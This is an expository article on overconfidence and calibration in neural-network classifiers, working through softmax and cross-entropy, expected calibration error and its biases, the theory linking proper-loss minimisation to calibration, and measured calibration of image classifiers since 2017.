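# Overconfidence in neural networks as a gap between training objective and learned behaviour

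## Confidence, calibration and the training objective

A neural network is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher than its accuracy justifies. For example, a network that sorts photographs might assign a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 answers and get only 750 right. Weather forecasters worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. Current interest in it dates from 2017, when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues) found that the probabilities given by accurate deep networks of the time matched their accuracy less closely than those of smaller, older networks.

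The probabilities matter because other decisions depend on them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. This works only if the network's probabilities reflect how likely its predictions are to be correct.

Overconfidence is puzzling because the usual training procedure seems to rule it out. Engineers train most classifiers to minimise a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Many of the resulting networks still predict the wrong probabilities, usually by being too confident.

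### One image through a classifier

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example of a classifier that labels a four-pixel greyscale image as cat, chicken or dog. For each class, the classifier multiplies the pixel values by a set of weights and adds up the results. These raw scores, called logits, are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. A deep network has many layers of computation between the pixels and the logits, but its last step is also a weighted sum for each class.

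Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1 (these sum to 3.5), so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Here the powers are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, the total is 13.09, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier therefore picks "chicken", and its confidence, the probability of the answer it picks, is 0.69.

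The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. Multiplying all three by 2 would raise the confidence from 0.69 to 0.90, but the answer would still be "chicken". A network can therefore become more confident without changing any of its answers, and so without becoming more accurate.

Training measures how good a classifier's output is with a loss such as cross-entropy, also called log loss. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Suppose it gives an image a probability of about 0.69 of showing a chicken and 0.1 of showing a dog. The loss is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and about 2.3 if it shows a dog. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce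 very large losses.

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the chicken image, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A step in the opposite direction raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of training examples for each step, because calculating the slope over the whole training set every time would take too much computation.

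If one step moves the logits by exactly these amounts, the logits become 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20, the confidence rises from 0.69 to 0.78, and the loss drops from 0.37 to 0.25. The answer was already correct and stays the same, so the step changes only the confidence. The next step on the same image will raise the confidence again, since the slope reaches zero only when the probability reaches 1.

Such a procedure need not end in certainty about everything, because inputs that look alike can carry different labels. The same textbook gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. A classifier that gives "shirt" 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.67 on such photos, while one that gives it 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.98. The expected loss is lowest at 0.6 because the slopes cancel there. A photo labelled "shirt" pushes the logit up with strength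 0.4 and one labelled "T-shirt" pushes it down with strength 0.6, but the first kind occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%. A loss is called proper if, like this one, its expected value is minimised by the true probabilities. The slopes can cancel only if both labels occur among photos that the network treats alike.

### What calibration means

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Let Ŷ be the class that a model picks, P̂ its confidence in that class, and Y the true class. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

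P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = *p* ) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* is correct. Of a hundred answers given with confidence 0.8, eighty should be correct. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which the fraction of correct answers is smaller than *p*.

Calibration is defined over groups of answers. A single answer given with confidence 0.7 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.7 was a bad number. As Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calibration can only be judged over a group, such as ten answers at 0.7 of which seven are right. Calibration also does not determine what probability a particular event should be given. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that two weather forecasters can both be calibrated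 while one gives a 60% chance of rain for tomorrow and the other 30%, because they may be grouping days by different information.

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy (vertical axis) against confidence (horizontal axis). A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. (*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) swaps the two sides of the diagonal, which can confuse readers who first met these diagrams in that survey.) Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plot one point or bar per bin. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, and a large gap may come from only a few.

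### Expected calibration error, by hand

To get a single number out of the diagram, most researchers use the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × | accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin |.

Here is the calculation for a hundred invented answers in three groups.

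| Confidence group | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| All | 100 | 0.835 | 77 | 0.77 | | **ECE = 0.105** |

The stated confidence differs from accuracy by about ten points on average. ECE does not measure the direction of the error because it takes absolute values. The lowest group is underconfident, and the other two are overconfident. Identifying overconfidence therefore also requires the sign of the difference. In this table, mean confidence exceeds overall accuracy by 6.5 points.

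The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the two lower groups gives one group of fifty answers with a mean confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.70. Their opposite errors nearly cancel, so the ECE drops from 0.105 to 0.065 for the same model. Splitting bins can raise the ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through nine predictions whose ECE rises from 0.104 with five bins to about 0.176 with ten. More than half of the higher figure comes from one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92, which the split leaves alone in its bin.

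Using very many bins does not solve this, because bins with few answers are noisy and the noise always counts as error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at confidence 0.8, eight should be right, but by chance it will often be seven or nine, and the bin's accuracy will differ from 0.8 by almost 0.10 on average. With a thousand answers in the bin, the average difference would be 0.01. ECE uses absolute differences, so bins whose accuracy is too high by chance don't cancel those whose accuracy is too low, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE.

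Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE). They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed the same distribution as those of a real image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 answers each. The usual ECE with fifteen equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. In a further simulation, detecting a true miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 only gaps above 10% could be detected reliably. Bins that each hold the same number of answers did better than bins of equal width. The bias shrinks as the test set grows, so comparing ECE across test sets of different sizes is risky. The bias is too small to explain away miscalibration itself, since the largest gap that Guo and colleagues reported was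 over 16 points, on 10,000 test images.

Another defect of ECE is that its standard form uses only the probability of the top class. Suppose two networks in a self-driving car both give "no creature" a probability of 0.6 for the same image, but one gives "person" 0.35 and "animal" 0.05, while the other swaps those two values. ECE does not distinguish between the two outputs, though the car might well need to brake differently. Class-wise calibration is stricter because it looks at the probability of each class separately. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once, so among the inputs that get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the three classes must occur in those proportions. Lane notes that binning whole lists is impractical because most of the bins would be empty. The top-class version is usually enough for studying overconfidence, since confidence is by definition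 about the answer the model picks.

Better estimators now exist, including smooth versions that don't use bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to a model's probabilities on one part of the data and then measure how much it helps on another part. If the correction helps, the probabilities were off. This estimate is too low on average, which makes it a more cautious basis for claiming that a model is miscalibrated, and it can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. Still, most published comparisons use plain ECE. Readers can usually put some trust in a ten-point difference between models, but little in a difference of a point or two unless the test set is large.

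### Calibrated and useless

A model can pass all of these tests without distinguishing between inputs. Lane gives the example of a two-class problem in which 60% of the examples belong to class 1. A model that predicts class 1 with 60% confidence for every input is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

*JUCAL* (2026) describes how to bring a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) to zero by keeping its answers but replacing the confidence of each one with the classifier's overall accuracy. Accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence scores no longer show which answers are doubtful. In finite samples, ECE can even favour less informative forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a case in which a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event gets a worse measured ECE than one who always states the average.

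Unlike ECE, cross-entropy also rewards a model for separating the classes. Suppose a second model, on Lane's problem, gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, and both figures are accurate. It is as well calibrated as the constant model, but its expected loss is 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the constant model. The expected loss is the sum of a miscalibration error, which is zero for both models, and a refinement error, which recalibration cannot remove. The refinement error is smaller the better a model separates the classes. The designers of a classifier want probabilities that are calibrated and as informative as the input allows, and ECE measures only calibration.

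### Where a gap can open

The phrase "what the network was trained to do" conflates four things that can differ. The example of the blurry photographs, 60% of which show shirts and 40% T-shirts, is enough to show how they differ.

First there is the aim. The designers want honest probabilities on new inputs, the ones that the network will meet in use.

The population loss is a mathematical proxy for that aim. It is the expected cross-entropy on new examples from the same source as the training data. For the blurry photographs it is lowest, at 0.67, when the network gives "shirt" a probability of 0.6. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, but examples held out from training give an estimate. The population loss no longer matches the aim when the network is used on data from a different source. If the new photographs come from a shop that sells mostly T-shirts, a network that minimises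 the population loss will be overconfident about shirts.

SGD has no access to the population loss, so it works on the training loss, the average over a finite set of examples in which each photograph typically appears with a single label. A network flexible enough to memorise the photographs can give each label a probability of 0.99. Its training loss is then 0.01, far below the honest network's 0.67. If it also outputs "shirt" at 0.99 for every new blurry photograph, it will be right 60% of the time, and its population loss will be about 1.85. The memorising network therefore has a lower training loss than the honest network but a higher population loss. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines ECE separately for the training set and for new examples. Under these definitions, the memorising network has an ECE of 0.01 on the training set and 0.39 on new examples.

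Finally, the learned model depends on when training stops. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the training loss further, so there is no minimum for the optimiser to reach. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked an 18-layer image classifier through training and split its loss on held-out images into calibration error and refinement error. The two errors were lowest at different times, and stopping when their sum was lowest minimised neither.

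These gaps can offset one another. An optimiser that stops well short of the lowest training loss fails at the third level, but it may leave the network less confident than it would be at that loss, and so closer to the aim at the first level.

Overconfidence is a clear example of an objective-behaviour gap, a systematic difference between what a training objective rewards, or was meant to reward, and what the trained system does. The intended behaviour is numerical, since predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, whereas in many other such gaps the designers' intention is disputed. Anyone with enough held-out data can measure the distance from this target, subject to the defects of ECE. Overconfidence can also be explained without attributing goals or plans to the network, because a classifier's confidence is only the largest output of a softmax, and the steps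 that raise it are multiplications and subtractions.

One hypothesis is that the gap comes from the optimiser. A network learns many patterns from its training set, some of which hold there only by accident. SGD may penalise these accidental patterns too weakly, so they keep adding to the logits without improving accuracy on new inputs. The rival explanations are that the loss on a finite training set may itself favour excess confidence, or that the training data differ from the inputs the network receives in use.

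"Too weakly" could be relative to what minimising the training loss requires or to what minimising the population loss would require. If the standard is the training loss, lowering that loss further should bring confidence back towards accuracy. If it is the population loss, SGD may be minimising the training loss correctly, and lowering the training loss further could make the overconfidence worse.

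## When minimising the loss yields calibrated predictions

Both readings of "too weakly" assume that a low enough loss produces calibrated probabilities. For cross-entropy, this is certain only if the search covers every possible predictor. In practice, a network can represent only some functions, and gradient descent seldom finds the best of those. Calibration can still follow from the weaker condition that no relabelling of the model's outputs, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, would lower the loss.

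### Proper losses

Cross-entropy is a proper loss. The blurry photographs showed this for a true probability of 0.6, and it holds for any other. With two possible labels, 1 and 0, let *q* be the true probability of label 1 and *v* the probability that the model gives it. The expected cross-entropy is

−*q* ln *v* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *v*).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to *v* is (*v* − *q*) ÷ (*v*(1 − *v*)). This is negative when *v* is below *q* and positive when *v* is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at *v* = *q*, whatever *q* is. Cross-entropy is strictly proper because no other *v* gives as low an expected loss. The squared loss (*y* − *v*)², where *y* is the label, is also strictly proper, and forecasters call it the Brier score.

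Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper. With the absolute loss |*y* − *v*| and a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4*v*, which is lowest at *v* = 1. A network that minimised this loss would therefore be overconfident. This explanation does not apply to networks trained on cross-entropy, which is a proper loss.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" on each question in a set, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Its expected log loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.765. Most of that comes from the 30% of questions where "yes" is wrong, each of which has a loss of about 2.3. If the model assigned 0.7 instead, the expected log loss would fall to about 0.611, and the expected squared loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

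Small calibration errors add little to the log loss. A model with 75% confidence and 70% accuracy has a log loss only 0.006 (about 1%) above the minimum of 0.611. A given error adds much more when the model is nearly certain. Overconfidence of twenty percentage points adds 0.154 to the loss at 90% confidence and 0.461 at 99%.

### Splitting the loss in two

The 0.765 in the example consists of 0.154 that the model could avoid by stating the right number and 0.611 that would remain. The same split works for any predictor and any proper loss. For each output *v*, let *c* be the share of the inputs receiving that output whose label really is 1. Then

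expected loss = average of *d*(*v*, *c*) + average of *e*(*c*).

Here *e*(*c*) is the expected loss from stating *c* when *c* is the true frequency, and *d*(*v*, *c*) is the extra loss from stating *v* instead. The first average is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. For the squared loss, *d* is (*v* − *c*)² and *e* is *c*(1 − *c*). For log loss, *d* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and *e* is the entropy. According to Berta and colleagues, Frederick Sanders introduced the split for the Brier score in 1963, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper losses in general in 2009.

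The refinement error can have two sources. Suppose the questions on which the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 are an equal mix of two kinds. "Yes" is right 95% of the time for one kind and 45% for the other, which gives the overall 70%. A model that distinguished the two kinds and assigned those probabilities would have a log loss of 0.443. So of the 0.611 that remains after recalibration, 0.168 arises because the model lumps different questions together, and 0.443 because the answers are uncertain even when the two kinds are separated. The total loss does not show how large each share is. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* makes the same point about loss minimisation in general: a large loss may mean that the world is random, or that it has a structure too complex for the model family to capture.

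Relabelling the outputs can remove only the calibration error. The 0.168 remains because both kinds of question receive the same output.

### Calibration as a loss that no relabelling can lower

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. A post-processing function is any rule that turns the model's output into another probability without using the input again.

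The first half of the proof starts with a calibrated predictor and groups together all the inputs for which it predicts *v*. By calibration, a fraction *v* of these inputs have label 1. Since the loss is proper, replacing *v* with any other number cannot lower the expected loss on this group. The same holds for every group, so replacing the predicted value in each one cannot lower the average loss over all of them.

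For the other half, suppose the predictor is not calibrated. Then the true frequency differs from the stated *v* in some groups, which together have positive probability. Let the post-processing function replace each *v* with the true frequency in its group. Because the loss is strictly proper, this lowers the expected loss in every group where the two numbers differed and leaves it unchanged in the others, so the overall expected loss falls.

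A predictor can be calibrated even if it is far from the true probabilities and from the lowest possible loss, as long as relabelling its outputs cannot reduce the remaining loss. Berta and colleagues later extended this result to any number of classes. They split the loss into calibration error, which the best post-processing function removes, and refinement error, which remains.

Decision trees illustrate the theorem. A tree sorts inputs into leaves and assigns one probability to each leaf. Changing those probabilities gives another tree of the same shape, so a tree that minimises the expected loss among trees of that shape must be calibrated. A neural network's probabilities can't be changed as freely. A post-processing function may map 0.700 to 0.2 and 0.701 to 0.9, and a network of ordinary size should not be expected to reproduce such arbitrary jumps.

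### Nearly calibrated, nearly optimal

For networks, Błasiok and colleagues limit how quickly a correction can change as the output changes. A correction *η* moves each output *v* to *v* + *η*(*v*). It must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning the corrections to two outputs differ by no more than the outputs themselves do, and the corrected value must stay between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any such correction achieves.

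They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed in 2008:

smCE = the largest value of E[ (*y* − *v*) · *η*(*v*) ] over all 1-Lipschitz functions *η* with values between −1 and 1.

The function *η* is a test function. If labels of 1 are rarer than the model predicts in some range of outputs, a test function that is negative there makes the product positive and reveals the error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows that the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) has the same form, except that it allows every test function between −1 and 1, however sharply it varies.

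Restricting the test functions to smooth ones prevents a tiny change in predictions from causing a large change in the measured error. Suppose that half of all labels are 1 and a perfectly calibrated predictor always outputs 0.5. Now change its output to 0.51 on inputs with label 1 and 0.49 on the others. Each output moves by only 0.01, but every input at 0.51 now has label 1 and every input at 0.49 has label 0, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0049, because a smooth test function cannot take very different values at 0.49 and 0.51. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) compares calibration measures with the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, and shows that smooth calibration error tracks that distance while ECE and the usual binned measures do not.

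The main theorem bounds the post-processing gap from both sides:

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · smCE.

Both inequalities come from expanding a square. After a correction *η*, the squared loss is (*y* − *v* − *η*)², which equals the old loss (*y* − *v*)² minus 2(*y* − *v*)*η* plus *η*². On average the middle term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the last term is never negative. No correction can therefore lower the loss by more than 2 · smCE. For the other side, take the test function that attains the smooth calibration error, call that error *s*, and use *s* times the test function as the correction. The middle term now lowers the loss by 2*s*², and the last term adds back at most *s*². The loss falls by at least *s*². (Clipping the corrected outputs to the range from 0 to 1 can only help.)

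Neither constant can be improved. The predictor that predicts 0.49 and 0.51 has a gap of 0.0097, almost twice its smooth calibration error of 0.0049. At the other end of the range, the model that predicts 0.9 and is right 70% of the time has a gap of 0.04, the square of its smooth calibration error of 0.2.

Because of the square, the gap must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01. If we know only that no gentle correction improves the squared loss by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error could still be as large as 0.1.

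Cross-entropy needs a modified version, because its value has no upper limit. Imagine two equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor that says almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error is close to 0.05, but as the outputs approach certainty, the cross-entropy that a correction can save grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the logit, ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)), and let it move the logit by at most 4. They adapt the calibration measure in the same way, with test functions that depend on the logit and change at most a quarter as fast as it does. The bounds become

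2 · smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 · smCE,

where smCE now stands for the adapted measure, which is never smaller than the original one. This version suits networks, whose last step turns logits into probabilities. It also covers a simple form of overconfidence directly. If all of a network's logits are too large by the same factor, shrinking them towards zero is a permitted correction, provided that none has to move by more than 4.

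### Logistic regression on overlapping classes

The condition can fail even for an ordinary model such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a logit and has no further layers. Błasiok and colleagues quote a claim from the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly. They give a counterexample with a single input *x*.

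Half the examples belong to class 0, with *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes overlap and are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. Outside the overlap, *x* determines the class. The true probability therefore rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy has a logit of about 1.45*x*.

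| Range of *x* | Share of examples | True probability of class 1 | Probability from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

This model is right half the time when its confidence in its answer is 0.8, and always right when its confidence is 0.85. It is overconfident in the middle and underconfident at the ends, with an ECE of about 0.12.

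The same family includes a perfectly calibrated model. Setting the weight on *x* to zero gives a constant output of 0.5, which is calibrated because the classes are equally common. But its expected loss is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve, so minimising the loss favours the fitted curve. Separating the classes lowers that curve's loss by more than its miscalibration raises it. A post-processing function could remove the miscalibration and keep the separation by mapping every output between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5 and the rest to 0 or 1. This would reduce the loss to 0.347, the lowest possible. Logistic regression cannot represent the result because its logit must be a straight line in *x*.

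The failure occurs because the family is not closed under post-processing, meaning that correcting one of its members can produce a function outside the family. Scarce data and poor optimisation are not to blame, since the curve exactly minimises the population loss. Restricted families cause a related problem even where calibration is not the goal. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) notes that minimising log loss selects the member closest to the truth in KL divergence, which need not be the member whose predictions are closest on average. In one construction with two candidates, the better candidate has a small average error, while the one with the lower log loss has an error of the order of the square root of that value.

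### Why deep networks might satisfy the condition

A deep network can represent a gentle post-processing function by adding a few layers. This makes it plausible that deep networks avoid the problem of logistic regression, but a network that can represent a correction may not have learned it. Błasiok and colleagues offer three possible reasons why trained networks might have no useful correction left to make, only one of which is supported by a proof.

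If a network is badly calibrated, a few more layers and further training could noticeably lower its loss on new data. Engineers who build state-of-the-art models look for such improvements, so the models they release should have few left, which is one reason to expect good calibration. This heuristic argument assumes that engineers can train the added layers well enough to find the improvement, and it is weakest for small errors. Correcting a uniform overconfidence of five percentage points would lower the squared loss by at most 0.0025, and an engineer would probably not redesign a network for that.

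The proved result concerns structural risk minimisation, which minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity. Suppose the penalty is *λ* times a measure of complexity, such as the number of layers. Suppose also that applying a gentle correction to any predictor in the family gives another predictor in the family, with complexity at most 1 higher. The correction then raises the penalty by at most *λ*. If it lowered the squared loss by more than *λ*, the corrected predictor would have a lower total, so the original would not be the minimiser. The post-processing gap is therefore at most *λ*, and the smooth calibration error is at most √*λ*. With a penalty of 0.0001 per layer, the error is at most 0.01.

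The proof is complete, but whether it applies to actual training is conjecture. SGD does not minimise an explicit penalty of this kind. Many theorists suspect that it behaves as if it did (implicit regularisation), but nobody has identified the penalty. If they are right, and the penalty grows only mildly when a correction is added to the network, calibration follows.

The last suggestion, a conjecture that Błasiok and colleagues call informal and speculative, is about SGD itself. In a deep enough network, SGD may easily be able to change the weights so that the network computes a corrected version of its current function. If such a change lowered the loss, SGD would have made it before training ended. Of the three suggestions, this is the closest to the hypothesis about weak penalties, because it would fail if SGD were slow to make corrections that lower the loss.

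A companion theorem uses a counting argument instead of the explicit penalty. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider the network with the lowest squared loss among all networks of *n* nodes. If a small network of *k* nodes can detect miscalibration in it, then a network with slightly more than *n* nodes can correct the error and lower the loss by some amount *α*. But the lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by *α* at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the best network is calibrated to within √*α*, even inside the subgroups that a *k*-node network can identify.

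With *k* = 10 and *α* = 0.01, the error exceeds 0.1 for at most 1,200 network sizes, which is few among networks with millions of nodes. But the theorem describes only the best network of a given size, and the paper states that it does not cover SGD or the number of training examples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the equivalence to language models, where it is still an informal assumption that training leaves no easy gains.

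### The population loss and the training loss

All of these guarantees concern the population loss. Błasiok and colleagues ignore the difference between the population loss and the training loss. They consider this reasonable when data are plentiful, as when a language model sees each training text only once. Where the difference is large, the theorem still holds on the training set, but it describes calibration only on those examples.

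Suppose the network that memorised the blurry photographs is corrected so that each of its confidences of 0.99 becomes 0.6. This cuts the expected loss on new photographs from about 1.85 to 0.67, but raises the loss on the training photographs from 0.01 to 0.51. A correction can therefore greatly reduce a network's population loss even when no correction would usefully reduce its training loss. This is how Błasiok and colleagues reconcile their theory with overconfident image classifiers. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* likewise found that networks were nearly calibrated on their training sets even when they were poorly calibrated on new data.

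Two later papers try to relate the two losses for binary classifiers. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training with a penalty of *λ* times the squared norm of the learned function. If the family is closed under gentle corrections, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most √(*λ* + the optimisation error), where the optimisation error is the difference between the penalised loss that training reached and the lowest possible one. On new data, the bound has further terms that grow with the complexity of the family and shrink with the number of training examples.

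The closure condition is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami found that it fails for kernel models, which base predictions on similarity to the training examples, when they use the common Gaussian kernel. A bound still holds without the condition, but making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as much data instead of 100. The strength of the penalty, *λ*, also has to be right. In Fujisawa and Futami's experiments with kernel regression on synthetic data, calibration error was high when *λ* was very small, because the model overfitted, and rose again when *λ* was too large.

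Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, come closer to neural networks trained by gradient descent. They bound the smooth calibration error on new data by the same error on the training set plus a generalisation gap. For networks with one hidden layer, and under strong assumptions that include training data separable by a clear margin, the bound on the training-set calibration error falls as training goes on. The bound on the generalisation gap rises, because longer training makes more complex functions reachable. Since both are upper bounds, they do not show whether long training harms or helps calibration. In this proof, the calibration error on the training set becomes small because the network's probabilities approach the training labels, 0 or 1, as the memorising network's do.

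## Overconfidence on new data: the measurements since 2017

In theory, a network can be calibrated on its training examples and badly overconfident on all other data. Researchers have measured how often this happens in practice, mostly with image classifiers, and their results since 2017 do not all agree.

### The 2017 experiments

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues measured the much larger networks then in use. Their best-known comparison tested two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, which uses shortcuts that carry signals past some layers to make such depth practical, classified more images correctly, but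 its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

The table gives a selection of their results, before any correction, with the average number of training examples per class.

| Data | Examples per class | Network | ECE on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 450 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 450 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.104 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 450 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 |
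| CIFAR-10, photographs | 4,500 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 4,500 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 4,500 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1,300 | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 |
| 20 News, articles | 450 | Word-averaging network, 3 layers | 0.080 |
| Reuters, articles | 550 | Word-averaging network, 3 layers | 0.009 |
| Street View, house numbers | 60,000 | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 |

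Most of the tested networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10, so the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 is an extreme case. The contrast between old and new networks also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the LeNet and the DenseNet were about equally well calibrated. The 110-layer ResNet had more than three times the ECE on CIFAR-100 that it had on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 45,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class and is also harder to classify. A network that makes few mistakes can be only slightly overconfident on average, and the two networks with the lowest ECE in the table had error rates of only 2% and 3%.

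Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. Adding layers to a ResNet on CIFAR-100 or widening its layers raised its ECE substantially, even where the changes made the network more accurate. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated at both high and low learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

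Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, had the opposite effect. Increasing it improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, bringing confidence closer to accuracy on new images, and this continued well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. The result is therefore relevant to the hypothesis about weak penalties.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality". This is cautious, because several of their comparisons changed one factor and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Those comparisons are decent evidence that depth, width and weight decay affected calibration in the networks tested, but they don't show how.

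The most informative measurement tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes over the data, the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images immediately dropped. The log loss then rose while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on those 71 and 0.1 on the other 29, so its average log loss is 0.83. After more training, it classifies 73 correctly and gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on those, but only 0.02 on the other 27. An engineer who tracks only the error rate would keep training because it has fallen by two points, even though the log loss has risen to 1.09.

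*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in present-day models. It found that image classifiers and language models answering multiple-choice questions were better calibrated early in training. Later training improved accuracy slightly but increased calibration error much more.

### Image classifiers after 2017

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) on 180 models from 16 families, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

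Three model families, Vision Transformer (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT, combined high accuracy with good calibration. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture designed for language. Neither ViT nor MLP-Mixer uses convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across the picture. BiT consists of ResNets, which do use them, so the older architecture could also be well calibrated. Developers had pretrained all three on large labelled collections before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. A small ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, and a large one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and not from ImageNet's labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

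Other families were less well calibrated. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was poorly calibrated. SimCLR, pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, pretrained on social-media hashtags, were worse calibrated than ordinary ResNets of similar accuracy, even after a correction for average overconfidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was underconfident, with confidence below its accuracy. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which replaces the 0s and 1s in the training labels with less extreme numbers. Most of the remaining models were slightly overconfident on ImageNet.

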